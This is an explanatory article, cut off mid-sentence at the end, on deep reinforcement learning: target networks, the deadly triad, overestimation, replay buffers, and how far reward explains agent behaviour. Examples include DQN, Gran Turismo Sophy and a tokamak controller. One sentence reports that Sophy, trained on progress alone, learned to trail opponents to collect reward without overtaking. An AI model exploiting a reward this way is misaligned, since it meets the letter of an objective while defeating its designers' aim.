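# Auxiliary mechanisms in deep reinforcement learning and how far reward explains agent behaviour

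## What does a deep reinforcement learning system contain besides its reward?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns to act by trial and error. The agent takes actions in an environment such as a video game or a robot simulator. The training process assigns a number, the reward, to each step or whole attempt, and a learning rule adjusts the agent to make high-reward behaviour more frequent. In deep reinforcement learning, the learning rule adjusts a neural network with many layers. Deep reinforcement learning became widely known in the 2010s through programs that played Atari games and Go, and engineers have since used it to drive simulated race cars, control fusion plasmas, play table tennis and train language models.

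Besides a reward, deep reinforcement learning systems contain stores of old experience, spare copies of networks, extra prediction tasks, penalties, and caps on the size of an update. The common summary that these systems learn by maximising reward is roughly right as a description of what their designers want. But how much of an agent's behaviour can be attributed to its reward depends on what these other parts do. It also depends on what "attributed" means, which is less obvious than it seems.

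### A corridor with two exits

As an example, an agent starts on square 1 of a corridor of three squares, numbered 1 to 3 from left to right. It can step left or right. Stepping left off square 1 ends the game and earns one coin, while stepping right off square 3 ends it and earns ten. Every other step earns nothing.

The square under the agent is the state, the step is the action, and the number of coins is the reward. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions given what it observes, and the rule may involve chance. The return is the sum of future rewards, with later ones discounted by a factor gamma (γ) between 0 and 1:

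$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

When the discount factor γ is 0.9, walking straight to the right-hand exit has a return of 0.9 × 0.9 × 10 = 8.1 from the start, against 1 for the single coin. When γ is 0.3, the return from the ten coins falls to 0.9, so the best policy is to go left. The discount is therefore part of the goal, even though it is usually listed among the technical settings.

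A Q-function estimates the return that follows from taking a given action in a given state. Q-learning builds one by applying this update after every step:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\big[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,\big]$$

Here s is the state, a the action, r the reward received, s′ the next state, and a′ ranges over the actions available there. The learning rate α sets how far the old estimate moves towards the target, which is r + γ max Q(s′,a′), or just r if the game has ended.

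All estimates start at 0, and α is 0.5. On the agent's first walk to the right-hand exit, the estimates for squares 1 and 2 don't change, because the reward and the next estimate are both 0. On square 3 the target is 10, so Q(3, right) rises to 5. On the second walk, the step from 2 to 3 still has a reward of 0, but its target is now 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, so Q(2, right) rises to 2.25. Q(1, right) first changes on the third walk, when it rises to about 1.01. Using one estimate to update another is called bootstrapping. It lets the ten coins affect decisions made well before the agent receives them, but it also means that an error in one estimate carries into the next.

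If an agent's early attempts all happened to go left, its estimate for left is positive and its estimate for right is still 0. If it always takes the action with the highest estimate, it will keep going left and collecting one coin. Designers therefore make the agent act at random some of the time. This works with Q-learning because the max in the target uses the best next action by current estimates, whether or not the agent then takes it. Q-learning is therefore off-policy, meaning that it learns about the greedy policy from data gathered by a more random one. An on-policy method learns about the policy that gathers the data, including its random steps, so it can make little use of data from earlier policies.

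The other basic approach drops the table of estimates and adjusts the policy directly. If the policy π has adjustable parameters θ, the simplest policy-gradient update is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\, G_t\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

The gradient term is the direction in parameter space that makes the action just taken more probable, and the return G sets the size of the push. The logarithm comes from a short piece of calculus. The average return is a sum over possible games of probability times return; only the probability depends on θ; and the gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm. Averaged over games that the current policy plays, the update therefore points uphill in average return. (Strictly, with discounting, each term needs a further factor γ^t, which implementations commonly leave out.)

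Suppose a single parameter sets the probability of going right on square 1 through a logistic curve, both actions start at probability one half, and α is 0.1. A game that goes straight right raises the parameter by 0.1 × 8.1 × 0.5, or about 0.4. A game that takes the single coin lowers it by 0.05. Both games make the action the agent took more likely, and the agent comes to favour going right only because that update is about eight times as large. Programs usually subtract a baseline, such as the average return, so that games with below-average returns make their actions less likely. As long as the baseline does not depend on the action, this makes the updates less noisy without changing their average direction. Actor-critic methods combine a policy network, the actor, which chooses the actions, with a Q-function, the critic, which scores them during training.

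### The DQN algorithm, line by line

Six numbers describe the corridor completely, but no table can hold an estimate for every possible Atari screen. In 2015 Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues therefore used a neural network as the Q-function in *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning*. Their deep Q-network, or DQN, took in the last four screens, shrunk to 84 by 84 pixels, and output one estimate per joystick action. They trained a separate network for each of 49 games with the same settings, and on 29 of the games it reached more than 75 per cent of a professional tester's score.

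Q-learning with a neural network tends to be unstable. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning*, Bista (2026) lists as a practical pitfall the assumption that the convergence of tabular Q-learning carries over to networks. Much of the DQN program exists to address this instability.

| Step | What the program does | Does reward appear? |
|---|---|---|
| Set up | Creates an empty replay buffer, a Q-network with random weights, and an identical copy, the target network | No |
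| Act | Picks a random action with probability ε, otherwise the action with the highest Q-value | No |
| Observe | Sends the action to the game and reads off the reward and the next screen | Yes, as a reading |
| Store | Writes screen, action, reward and next screen into the buffer | Yes, as part of the record |
| Sample | Draws 32 stored transitions at random | Yes, as part of the record; it has no influence on the draw |
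| Compute target | Sets y to r if the episode ended, otherwise to r plus γ times the target network's highest Q-value for the next screen | Yes, in the calculation |
| Update | Takes one gradient step to shrink the squared gap between y and the Q-network's estimate | Only through y |
| Copy | Every C steps, overwrites the target network with the current Q-network | No |

The symbol for reward appears on four lines of the published pseudocode, but only one uses its value in a calculation. The remaining lines govern which experience the program gathers, which experience it reuses for training, and how far the targets lag behind the estimates. The number of lines is a poor measure of importance, because without r in the target line, nothing in the program would distinguish a good game from a bad one. But the reward's effect depends on what the other lines supply, and Mnih and colleagues found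 that performance dropped when they disabled the replay buffer or the target network.

Mnih and colleagues altered the reward in two ways that their paper mentions only in its account of the training settings. During training, they set every positive reward to 1 and every negative reward to −1, and they treated the loss of a life as the end of an episode. They evaluated the agents on the unmodified games, so the training objective differed from the score that the paper reports.

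### Sorting the additions

Replay buffers and target networks affect how training pursues the objective without changing the objective itself. The same is true of the optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into weight changes) and of normalisation, which keeps the numbers inside a network within a workable range. All of these can still determine which policy training produces, because a neural network rarely reaches the best possible policy, and the one it does reach depends on the course of training.

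Another addition is the auxiliary task, an extra prediction that helps train the agent's network but does not itself choose actions. For example, a network that plays from pixels can have a second output that predicts the next screen. The error on that prediction adjusts the early layers, which the action-choosing output also uses. After training, the agent can still play without the second output.

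The last group of mechanisms, which includes clipping, penalties, bonuses for trying varied actions, and extra reward for intermediate progress, changes the objective or the reward. Even if the training procedure worked perfectly, it would then maximise something other than the original score, called the effective objective.

It helps to classify components by what they do, because a component added for one purpose can have other effects. Mnih and colleagues clipped rewards largely to keep training stable with one learning rate across many games, but clipping changes the objective, because a 1-point target and a 100-point target then count the same. The reward can also affect which other components are needed. Some penalties in the racing agent described below grow with the square of the car's speed, which made training unstable, so its designers capped the gradients.

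Some components are hard to classify because they leave the objective alone but can still distort the agent's value estimates. DQN, for example, also clips the error in each update to between −1 and 1 to stabilise training. If an action's target is 10 one time in ten and otherwise 0, squared error would drive the estimate to the average, 1. With the error clipped, the upward and downward updates balance when 0.9 times the estimate equals 0.1, so the estimate settles at about 0.11. An agent trained this way would undervalue actions with rare, large rewards, though it is hard to say how often this matters in Atari.

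### What three working systems report

Gran Turismo Sophy is a racing agent that Sony AI built for the PlayStation game Gran Turismo. *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning* (Wurman, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) reports that a team of four copies lost to four of the world's best players by 86 points to 70 in July 2021, then won the rematch that October by 104 to 52. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) trains its agents with the same algorithm as Sophy, a variant of soft actor-critic.

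The physical controller comes from DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center. *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning* (Degrave, Felici and colleagues, 2022) describes a single network that sets the voltages of 19 magnetic coils 10,000 times a second to hold a hot plasma in shape inside the TCV, a fusion device. A more recent case is Ace, a table tennis robot. *Outplaying elite table tennis players with an autonomous robot* (Dürr, El Gheche and colleagues, 2026) reports that Ace won three of five matches against elite players in April 2025 and lost both its matches against professionals. Sony AI's *What Happened After the Nature Paper* (2026) reports later wins over seven ranked professionals between February and April 2026.

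| System | Components that leave the objective alone | What makes up the objective | What acts in the field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gran Turismo Sophy (Wurman and colleagues) | Replay buffer of 10 million entries with a fixed share for each driving scenario; slowly updated target networks; dropout; gradient clipping; standardised inputs | Eight hand-weighted reward terms (progress, passing, and penalties for leaving the course, wall contact, tyre slip and three sorts of collision), plus a bonus for varied actions | A policy network; on one track, two in succession |
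| TCV plasma controller (Degrave and colleagues) | Replay buffer; layer normalisation; a critic much larger than the policy, with a memory of past steps | A weighted blend of several tracking targets; a large negative reward when a run breaches a limit | The policy network alone, with its randomness removed |
| Ace (Dürr and colleagues) | A critic that sees the true state of the simulated ball, while the policy sees only noisy measurements | Returning a single ball so that it lands with a chosen speed and spin | A bank of policies, a motion planner with a collision check, and a library of serves |

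The last column matters as much as the others. In the plasma controller, the critic and the reward calculation remain in the simulator, and the machine receives a function that maps sensor readings and targets to voltages. Ace's serves did not come from reinforcement learning. A genetic algorithm generated the striking motions, human demonstrations supplied the toss, and expert players chose the serves that were hard enough to keep. Sophy's developers saved policies at intervals, ran them against one another, and had a committee choose which to race. This kind of selection also shapes behaviour, but it is not part of the reward function.

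None of the three trained on winning alone. Dürr and colleagues explain that Ace needed a surrogate training signal because winning or losing could not serve as one without a model of how human opponents behave. For Sophy, Wurman and colleagues found that progress alone was too simple a surrogate, because the agent would learn to sit behind a fast opponent and accumulate reward without risking a collision. They added the passing term to get it to overtake.

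Similar discount factors can cover very different lengths of time. Sophy makes ten decisions a second with a γ of 0.9896, so a reward ten seconds ahead is weighted at about 35 per cent of its full value. The plasma controller has a γ of 0.99, but because it makes decisions far more often, a reward only ten milliseconds ahead is discounted by about as much.

The table includes no auxiliary prediction tasks, and neither do the losses that Wurman and colleagues published. The closest thing to one is the critic in Sophy, the racing agent. It predicts 32 points on the distribution of possible returns, where an ordinary critic would predict only the average. These extra predictions pass through shared layers, but they are still predictions of return. Without them, Sophy would not have beaten the best human lap on one of its tracks.

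Training for language models has a different inventory. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, as fast becoming the standard for models that carry out tasks with tools. For each task the current model produces a group of N complete attempts, and each attempt i receives a score relative to its group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_N)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_N)}$$

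Training then makes attempts with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely. The group average is the baseline, so no critic is needed. Dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale of the rewards, so in a group of two, rewards of 10 and 1 give the same scores, +1 and −1, as rewards of 2 and 1.

Under a clipping rule, an update gets no further credit for changing an attempt's probability beyond a set ratio. *Rethinking Agentic Reinforcement Learning In Large Language Models* (2026) explains such clipping as protection against large, destabilising changes, so it belongs with replay buffers and target networks. GRPO's other standard ingredient, a penalty for departing from a reference policy, belongs with the alterations to the objective. The reference policy is usually the model as it stood before this stage of training, and the penalty discourages departures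 from it even where they would raise the reward.

### Three meanings of "because of its reward"

Someone who says that an agent does something because of its reward may mean that the behaviour exists because training rewarded it, or rewarded an earlier behaviour it grew out of. This is a training explanation. They may instead be giving an optimality explanation, which predicts the behaviour from what would maximise return, without reference to the agent's past. Or they may mean that the agent represents reward and acts in order to get it, which is a motivational explanation.

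The first two readings often agree. When Degrave and colleagues asked only for a steady position and current, the controller produced a plasma with little elongation, a shape that avoids a vertical instability. We would expect this shape if we asked which plasma is easiest to hold, and the controller presumably learned it because runs with that shape scored well. Neither observation supports the motivational reading.

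One of Sophy's skills, the slipstream pass, depended on how training examples were sampled as well as on the reward. In this pass, a car tucks in behind an opponent on a long straight, where the air resistance is lower, and then pulls out and overtakes. Chances to practise this may come up only a few times in a race, or not at all, so Wurman and colleagues built special scenarios for it and tested the skill repeatedly over a thousand rounds of training. The success rate fluctuated even in their best configuration. They traced this to the replay buffer, because random draws from it sometimes contained too few examples of a given skill, and the network lost that skill. Forcing each training batch to include a fixed share of every scenario made the skills much steadier.

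The reward function was the same in the rounds where the car passed and the rounds where it failed, so an optimality explanation gives the same prediction for every round and is wrong about some. A training explanation can account for the skill's existence, since the passing term rewarded gaining ground on an opponent, but explaining its absence in a particular round also requires saying which transitions were sampled from the buffer. As for motivation, the policy network's inputs are the state of the car, the course ahead and the nearby opponents, but not the reward. The network could still represent reward internally, but the lapse is not evidence that the policy had begun to aim at something else, nor is the skill's return evidence that it was aiming at reward.

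## Why do value-learning systems use target networks?

DQN, the Atari program, computes its targets from a target network, a copy of the Q-network that stays fixed for thousands of updates at a time. The Q-network is therefore always learning from out-of-date estimates. Designers accept this drawback because bootstrapping with a neural network can drive value estimates far beyond any return the agent could obtain, even in an environment with no reward.

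### Two states and no reward

In the corridor example, each estimate had its own entry in a table, so raising Q(2, right) did not change Q(3, right). A neural network's estimates share weights, so updating one changes others, sometimes including the one that supplied the target. *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad* (van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues, 2018) explains the danger with an example that John Tsitsiklis and Benjamin Van Roy published in 1997.

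The example has two states and a value function with a single weight, w. The function estimates the value of the first state as w and the second as 2w. The first state leads to the second, where the process tends to stay, and every reward is 0. The correct value of both states is therefore 0, which the function represents exactly when w = 0.

Suppose that training updates only the first state, with a discount factor γ of 0.9 and a step size of 0.1. The target is the reward, 0, plus 0.9 times the value of the second state, which makes 1.8w. The update is

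$$w \leftarrow w + 0.1\,(1.8w - w) = 1.08\,w$$

Each update moves the first state's estimate towards its target, but the second state's value also depends on w, so the target moves 1.8 times as far in the same direction. The weight grows by 8 per cent with each update, and after 100 updates it is about 2,200 times its original size (1.08¹⁰⁰).

If w starts at 0.01, it ends near 22, and if it starts at −0.01, it ends near −22. The reward is zero in every update, so the final estimate depends only on the starting weight, the step size, the discount factor and the number of updates. An agent choosing between this worthless route and another with a return of 5 would take the worthless one in the first case and the good one in the second, only because the random starting weight had a different sign.

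This requires function approximation, bootstrapping and off-policy learning together. Function approximation here means that a single weight sets both values. The learning is off-policy because training visits only the first state, whereas an agent acting in this environment would spend most of its time in the second. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, in their textbook on reinforcement learning, call the combination the deadly triad.

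The third ingredient matters because restoring enough of the missing visits to the second state stops the divergence. At that state the target is again about 1.8w, the estimate is 2w, and a change in w moves the estimate twice as far, so an update gives w + 0.1 × 2 × (1.8w − 2w) = 0.96w. With two such updates for every one at the first state, w shrinks slightly, since 1.08 × 0.96 × 0.96 is about 0.995. With only one, w still grows, because 1.08 × 0.96 is about 1.04, so a training procedure that sampled the two states equally often would still diverge. Removing either of the other ingredients also prevents the divergence. A table has no shared weights, and GRPO, the language-model method described above, scores whole attempts and does not bootstrap.

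A target network leaves all three ingredients in place and delays the feedback between them. Suppose the program computes targets from a frozen copy of the weight, written w̄, and refreshes the copy every ten updates. Between refreshes the target stays at 1.8w̄, and each update closes a tenth of the remaining gap. After ten updates,

$$w = 1.8\,\bar w - 0.8\,\bar w \times 0.9^{10} \approx 1.52\,\bar w$$

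With ten refreshes in 100 updates, w grows by a factor of about 1.52¹⁰, or 66, compared with 2,200 without the copy. Refreshing every 100 updates would limit growth over the same period to a factor of 1.8. But each further refresh multiplies w again, and no refresh interval stops the growth.

When van Hasselt and colleagues gave the value function in this example a second adjustable weight, the estimates still shot up at first but then came back down to the correct value of zero. Neural networks have many adjustable weights, so the two-weight version may be the better guide to what happens in practice.

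### The highest of several noisy estimates

The max in the Q-learning target causes a separate problem: it biases the target upwards, even without shared weights. Suppose two actions both have a true value of 0, and each estimate is independently wrong by 1, upwards or downwards with equal probability. The higher estimate is +1 unless both errors are downwards, so its average is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. With ten actions, the average is more than 0.99. Each estimate is right on average, but taking the highest one selects for upward errors. Bootstrapping then passes the overestimate back to earlier states.

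Double Q-learning, which van Hasselt introduced in 2010, keeps two Q-functions and tosses a coin at each step to decide which one to update. If the toss picks Q₁, the update is

$$Q_1(s,a) \leftarrow Q_1(s,a) + \alpha\,\big[\,r + \gamma\, Q_2\big(s', \arg\max_{a'} Q_1(s',a')\big) - Q_1(s,a)\,\big]$$

So Q₁ determines which action counts as best, and Q₂ supplies its value. If their errors are independent, Q₂ is no more likely to overrate an action that Q₁ overrates than any other action, and the average target in the example is 0, the correct value. But when one action really is better and Q₁ sometimes selects the wrong one, the average target falls below the true maximum.

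DQN already has a second set of estimates in its target network. In a variant called Double DQN, the Q-network picks the action and the target network supplies the value. Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025), in *Deep Double Q-learning*, point out that the target network is only an earlier version of the Q-network, so the two share many errors and some overestimation remains. Their own algorithm trains two Q-functions, as two outputs of one network, on separate samples from the replay buffer. It overestimated less than Double DQN and scored higher on 47 of 57 Atari games. It still needs a delayed copy of each Q-function to keep the targets steady, which suggests that overestimation was only part of the reason for target networks.

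Overestimation does not always change what an agent does. If every estimate in a state is 50 too high, the same action still has the highest estimate. The agent's choices can change when it overestimates some actions more than others, for instance because it has rarely tried them and their estimates are noisier.

### How often Atari agents diverged

A calculation with two states cannot show how common these problems are in real networks. In 2018 van Hasselt and colleagues looked for them in 336 variants of DQN, running each variant three times on each of 57 Atari games. The runs were short, at about 20 million frames, and the networks were small, with two convolutional layers, so the figures apply to the deep reinforcement learning of that period rather than today's.

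With rewards clipped to between −1 and 1 and a γ of 0.99, no return can exceed 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 100 in magnitude. They therefore used the term soft divergence for any value estimate above 100 or below −100.

The variants included four ways of computing the target, chosen to separate the effect of the delay from the effect of overestimation. Delaying the target and reducing overestimation each made soft divergence less common. Plain Q-learning, with no target network, diverged softly in 61 per cent of runs. Inverse double Q-learning picks the action with the target network but takes its value from the Q-network being trained, so it reduces overestimation without freezing the values. It diverged softly in 33 per cent of runs. The two variants that took their values from the frozen copy were the most stable. One of them, double Q-learning, also corrected for overestimation and diverged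 softly in roughly 10 per cent of runs.

No run diverged without limit. Estimates often passed a million and then fell back below 100, much as in the two-weight version of the example. Runs with impossible value estimates tended to score badly, but some plain Q-learning runs played reasonably well with estimates around 1,000, presumably because the actions were still ranked correctly.

The experiments also varied each member of the triad:

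| What varied | Change | Plain Q-learning runs with soft divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrapping | From one reward before the estimate to ten | Fell from 94% to 21% |
| Function approximation | From small to larger networks | Rose from 53% to 67% |
| Off-policy sampling | From uniform replay to strong prioritisation | Rose from 52% to 77% |

The first row concerns multi-step returns. An ordinary target combines one observed reward with an estimate weighted by 0.99. A ten-step target combines ten observed rewards with an estimate weighted by 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.90. More of the target comes from rewards the agent received, so errors in the estimates are less likely to compound.

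The researchers expected larger networks to diverge less often, because they would behave more like a table, with less interference between states. Under plain Q-learning, larger networks instead diverged more often, though they also scored higher. In the last row, prioritisation means drawing transitions with large prediction errors more often, which moves the training data further from what the current policy would encounter. Even with double Q-learning, prioritisation raised the rate of soft divergence from 2 to 23 per cent.

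The best-scoring of all 336 configurations, reported in an appendix to the paper, had no target network, which complicates the case for using one. It combined plain Q-learning with ten-step returns, a large network and uniform replay. Short runs may have favoured it, because delayed targets slow learning. Still, the result shows that a target network was one of several ways to keep the estimates under control.

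### What theory guarantees

Target networks came into use because they worked, and proofs followed slowly. In *Breaking the Deadly Triad with a Target Network*, Zhang, Yao and Whiteson (2021) proved convergence for several algorithms whose value function is a weighted sum of fixed features, as in the two-state example. Their proofs required a penalty on large weights and a rule that pulls the target weights back whenever they leave a set region. Because of the penalty, the algorithms converge to a slightly different solution from that of the unpenalised updates. At the time, it was unknown whether Q-learning with an ordinary target network converged in this setting.

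Lee (2026), in *Target Updates May Stabilize Linear Q-Learning*, gives conditions under which a target network stabilizes linear Q-learning. If the program refreshes the target network after every update, the method is plain Q-learning. At the other extreme, the program waits until the Q-function fits the frozen targets as closely as its features allow before each refresh, which is projected value iteration. If projected value iteration converges under every possible sequence of greedy policies, then Q-learning with any sufficiently long refresh period also converges.

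Either end of the dial may be stable while the other is not. The two-state example can produce all four combinations of stable and unstable ends if the second state's value can be a different multiple of w. As before, rewards are zero, γ is 0.9 and training updates only the first state. Training repeatedly multiplies the weight by a constant factor, and the weight converges to the correct value of 0 when that factor lies between −1 and 1.

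| Value of the second state | Step size | Multiplier per update, no target network | Multiplier per refresh, very long period | Which converges? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w/2 | 0.1 | 0.945 | 0.45 | Both |
| −w/2 | 1.5 | −1.175 | −0.45 | Only with the target network |
| −2w | 0.1 | 0.72 | −1.8 | Only without it |
| 2w | 0.1 | 1.08 | 1.8 | Neither |

In the second row each step overshoots, and freezing the target means later steps can correct earlier ones. In the third row the target network does harm. Plain Q-learning shrinks the weight by 28 per cent per update because a rise in w lowers the target, and freezing the target removes this helpful feedback along with the harmful kind. The weight still converges if the target is refreshed every ten updates, but with twelve or more updates between refreshes it swings between positive and negative values of growing size.

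Lee's theorem assumes that the value function is linear in its features, that no feature is a linear combination of the others, and that training samples every state-action pair. The two-state example breaks the sampling condition, though rare visits to the second state would satisfy it and barely change the numbers. The theorem also requires a constant step size below a threshold that depends on the features. The proofs cover the average update, and the paper only outlines how to extend them to noisy samples. They also don't rule out failure at some intermediate update periods, even when training converges at both extremes.

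The same paper covers soft updates, which are common in actor-critic systems. At every step, the program moves the target weights a fraction β, usually small, of the way towards the current weights, instead of copying them at intervals. If projected value iteration is stable, soft updates converge for every sufficiently small positive β. When β is near 1, they are stable if plain Q-learning is, provided the target moves after each training step. If the target moves before the step, they may not be.

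Estimates that converge can still be inaccurate. The weights settle where the updates leave them unchanged on average, and Zhang and colleagues cite a counterexample in which the resulting estimates are arbitrarily far from the true values because the data came from a policy very unlike the one being evaluated. An agent whose learning is stable can therefore still act on inaccurate estimates of future reward.

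The only precise answers about how long the period should be are for tables. If there is no noise, a target network just slows learning in a table. Lee's formulas imply that, with γ at 0.9 and a step size of 0.1, ten updates of every entry shrink the worst-case error by about 10 per cent without a target network and about 7 per cent with one refreshed after the tenth.

Noise changes this. Weissmann, Aach and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Target Update Frequencies in Q-Learning*, treat each period as an attempt to estimate one round of exact value updates from random samples. If E is the error in the table at a refresh and η the sampling error of the following period, then on average

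$$E_{\text{next}} \le \gamma E + \eta$$

In each period between target-network updates, the discount factor γ shrinks the old error E, and sampling adds a new error η, which is inversely proportional to the square root of the period's length. With γ at 0.9 and a fixed period, the bound on the error levels off at 10η. Halving that limit requires a period four times as long, which is wasteful early in training, when E is large and a rough estimate is enough.

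Weissmann and colleagues prove that the period should therefore lengthen as training goes on. In their schedule, with a γ of 0.9, each period is about 3.5 per cent longer than the last, so it doubles roughly every twenty refreshes. The best fixed period needs more samples than this schedule, by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the accuracy required. The proof assumes that every state-action pair has at least some minimum chance of being selected at every step, that the randomness in rewards is bounded, and that the step size decreases within each period. It compares worst-case bounds, so the gain on a particular problem may be larger or smaller.

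In a small grid world, averaged over 50 runs, learning levelled off early with short fixed update periods and was slow with long ones. The schedule that lengthened the period during training avoided both problems. It also made a DQN agent more stable in Lunar Lander, a simple landing game, but the researchers had replaced the usual optimiser with a simpler one to match the theory. These experiments therefore provide little direct evidence about the large networks for which engineers invented target networks.

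### Doing without the second network

If a target network is one remedy among several, a system with enough of the others should be able to work without it. *Simplifying Deep Temporal Difference Learning* (Gallici, Fellows and colleagues, 2024) introduces such a system, PQN (parallelised Q-network), which has neither a target network nor a large replay buffer. PQN runs many copies of the game in parallel and trains its network on short stretches of fresh play.

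The main stabiliser is layer normalisation, which rescales a layer's outputs for each input separately to have an average of zero and a standard spread. In the two-state example, the trouble arose because the feature multiplying w was 1 in the first state and 2 in the second. If normalisation gave both states a feature of 1, both values would be w, and the same update would yield w + 0.1 × (0.9w − w) = 0.99w. Repeated updates would then shrink the weight towards zero without a target network.

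Real layers have many features, and two states with features of the same overall size can still differ in their pattern. Normalisation therefore leaves some room for instability, but Gallici and colleagues show that this instability has an upper bound that doesn't depend on which policy gathered the data. A penalty on large weights can offset what remains. They prove that a sufficiently wide network with both normalisation and this penalty converges, even off-policy, provided that the weights stay bounded, the step sizes shrink over time and the data come from a stable distribution. The last condition is a problem because the policy that gathers the data changes as the agent learns.

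Unlike a target network, the penalty changes the solution to which training converges, and a strong penalty pulls all the estimates towards zero, whatever the rewards. Gallici and colleagues therefore advise using it sparingly. Layer normalisation was enough without it in all their experiments except Baird's counterexample, a small problem designed to make value learning diverge. Even there, normalisation provided most of the stabilising effect.

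The researchers first compared PQN with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used on-policy method. On ten Atari games, PQN reached higher scores than PPO and trained in one hour instead of two and a half. On the full set of 57 games, it passed human level in 40, and with some extra play it matched the median score of Rainbow, an elaborate descendant of DQN that needs about three days per game. The researchers reported a fifty-fold speedup, though much of it comes from running the games and the network together on one graphics processor. PQN did worst on games where rewards are hard to find, a problem that a target network would not have fixed. In Craftax, an open-ended survival game, PQN scored 16 per cent and PPO scored 15.3 per cent.

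PQN makes up for the lost stability by addressing each part of the triad. Layer normalisation limits the interference that function approximation causes. Fresh data from parallel games keep the training distribution close to the current policy, although PQN, like other Q-learning, remains off-policy. The targets also rely less on bootstrapping because they blend returns over several lengths, with λ controlling how far they draw on observed rewards before using an estimate. When Gallici and colleagues used ordinary one-step targets by setting λ to 0, PQN did much worse than at their best value of 0.65. Removing layer normalisation also lowered performance. Adding back a buffer of a million transitions left the final score unchanged and made training take six times as long.

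Batch normalisation, an older technique, rescales each feature across a batch of examples rather than across the features of one example. CrossQ, which Bhatt and colleagues published in 2024, uses it to stabilise learning. According to Gallici and colleagues, CrossQ also needs double Q-learning, running averages of the batch statistics, and statistics computed over a mixture of data. These additions made PQN worse on the ten Atari games, but that result doesn't show how they affect CrossQ in its own setting. Batch normalisation helped PQN in Craftax, mainly when applied to the raw input.

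Streaming methods remove the most auxiliary mechanisms. They learn from each transition as it arrives and then discard it, as Q-learning with a table did in the corridor. PQN can run this way, with one copy of the game and one update per step, and Gallici and colleagues report that it stays stable. However, it learns faster with many copies, and a designer with a single physical robot cannot run thousands of them. Storing and reusing old experience remains attractive for such a designer, even though it makes the data more off-policy.

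## How does a replay buffer change what an agent learns to do?

A replay buffer stores past transitions for reuse in training. DQN's buffer held the latest million, and once it was full, each new entry replaced the oldest.

The most obvious reason to keep a replay buffer is to reuse data. DQN made an update on 32 samples for every four actions, so it trained on each transition about eight times before discarding it. Another reason is that successive moments of a game look nearly alike. A network that trained on them in order would receive many similar updates in a row and might lose what it had learned about situations it had not seen recently. *DQN Performance with Epsilon Greedy Policies and Prioritized Experience Replay* (Perkins, Escobar and Green, 2025) quotes this concern from Long-Ji Lin, who proposed replay in the early 1990s.

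Another reason Mnih and colleagues gave for using a buffer is that the current policy determines what data the agent gathers next. In the corridor, an agent whose estimates briefly favour going left will gather data mostly about the left-hand exit, and will base its next estimates on that lopsided sample. A buffer mixes in transitions from many earlier policies, so the training data change more slowly than the policy.

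A replay buffer determines which rewards the network trains on, how often, and whose actions led to them, but it doesn't change the reward function. In experiments that varied these factors under a fixed reward function, agents behaved very differently.

### Capacity, age and replay ratio

Enlarging a buffer gives the network more varied data, but it also keeps data from older policies. Fedus, Ramachandran and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting Fundamentals of Experience Replay*, separated these effects. They defined the capacity as the number of transitions in the buffer, and the age of the oldest policy as the number of updates since the agent gathered the oldest transition. The replay ratio is the number of updates per step of play, and once the buffer is full it links the other two:

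$$\text{replay ratio} = \frac{\text{age of the oldest policy}}{\text{capacity}}$$

For DQN the replay ratio is 250,000 / 1,000,000, or one update every four steps. Changing this ratio lets a researcher vary capacity while holding age fixed, or the reverse. Fedus and colleagues tested both with a version of Rainbow, an extension of DQN, on 14 Atari games with three runs per game. The table gives the median change in score from the standard setting.

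| Age of oldest policy (updates) | Capacity 100,000 | 316,000 | 1 million | 3.2 million | 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 million | −75% | −77% | −77% | −72% | −55% |
| 2.5 million | −78% | −74% | −57% | −17% | +29% |
| 250,000 | −70% | −57% | 0 (standard) | +13% | +18% |
| 25,000 | −32% | +12% | +17% | not run | not run |

Scores generally rise with capacity and fall with age. However, every agent in the table made the same number of updates, so agents with a lower replay ratio played more. The agent with 10 million transitions and an age of 250,000 played ten times as much as the standard one, and some of its advantage may come from the extra play. The fairest comparison is along the diagonal from the bottom left, where the replay ratio stays at DQN's 0.25. There, a buffer a tenth of the usual size lowered the median score by 32 per cent, and one ten times the usual size raised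 it by 29 per cent.

Old data held learning back in most games, but the exceptions were Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where rewards are very hard to find. In these two games, agents with a buffer of 10 million transitions scored much worse when all of their data came from recent policies. Fedus and colleagues report that such agents did not seem able to find the reward at all, so older data apparently supplied something the recent policies no longer did.

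For plain DQN, a tenfold increase in buffer capacity changed the score by only 0.1 per cent. The Rainbow agent in these experiments differs from DQN in four components, so Fedus and colleagues tested each one, this time on 20 games, by adding it to DQN and removing it from Rainbow. DQN benefited from a larger buffer only when they added multi-step returns, which are targets that sum several observed rewards before using an estimate. Removing multi-step returns was also the only change that stopped Rainbow from benefiting.

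It is odd that a larger buffer helps agents that use multi-step returns, because these returns seem badly suited to old data. In a three-step target, the second and third rewards followed actions that an earlier policy chose, so the target partly measures how well that earlier policy did. Rainbow does not correct for this. One possible explanation was that multi-step targets rely less on bootstrapping and so reduce the instability caused by the deadly triad. Fedus and colleagues tested this by reducing the weight on the bootstrapped estimate in one-step targets to match that in multi-step targets, but the larger buffer still brought no gain. They found some support for a different explanation, that multi-step targets are noisy and a larger, more varied buffer reduces the effect of that noise. When they removed a source of randomness from the games, the gain from a larger buffer shrank but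 did not disappear.

### Replaying some transitions more than others

DQN draws transitions from its buffer with equal probability. Prioritised replay favours transitions whose targets are far from the network's current estimates, on the grounds that the network has more to learn from them. If pᵢ is the size of that gap for transition i, the probability of drawing it is

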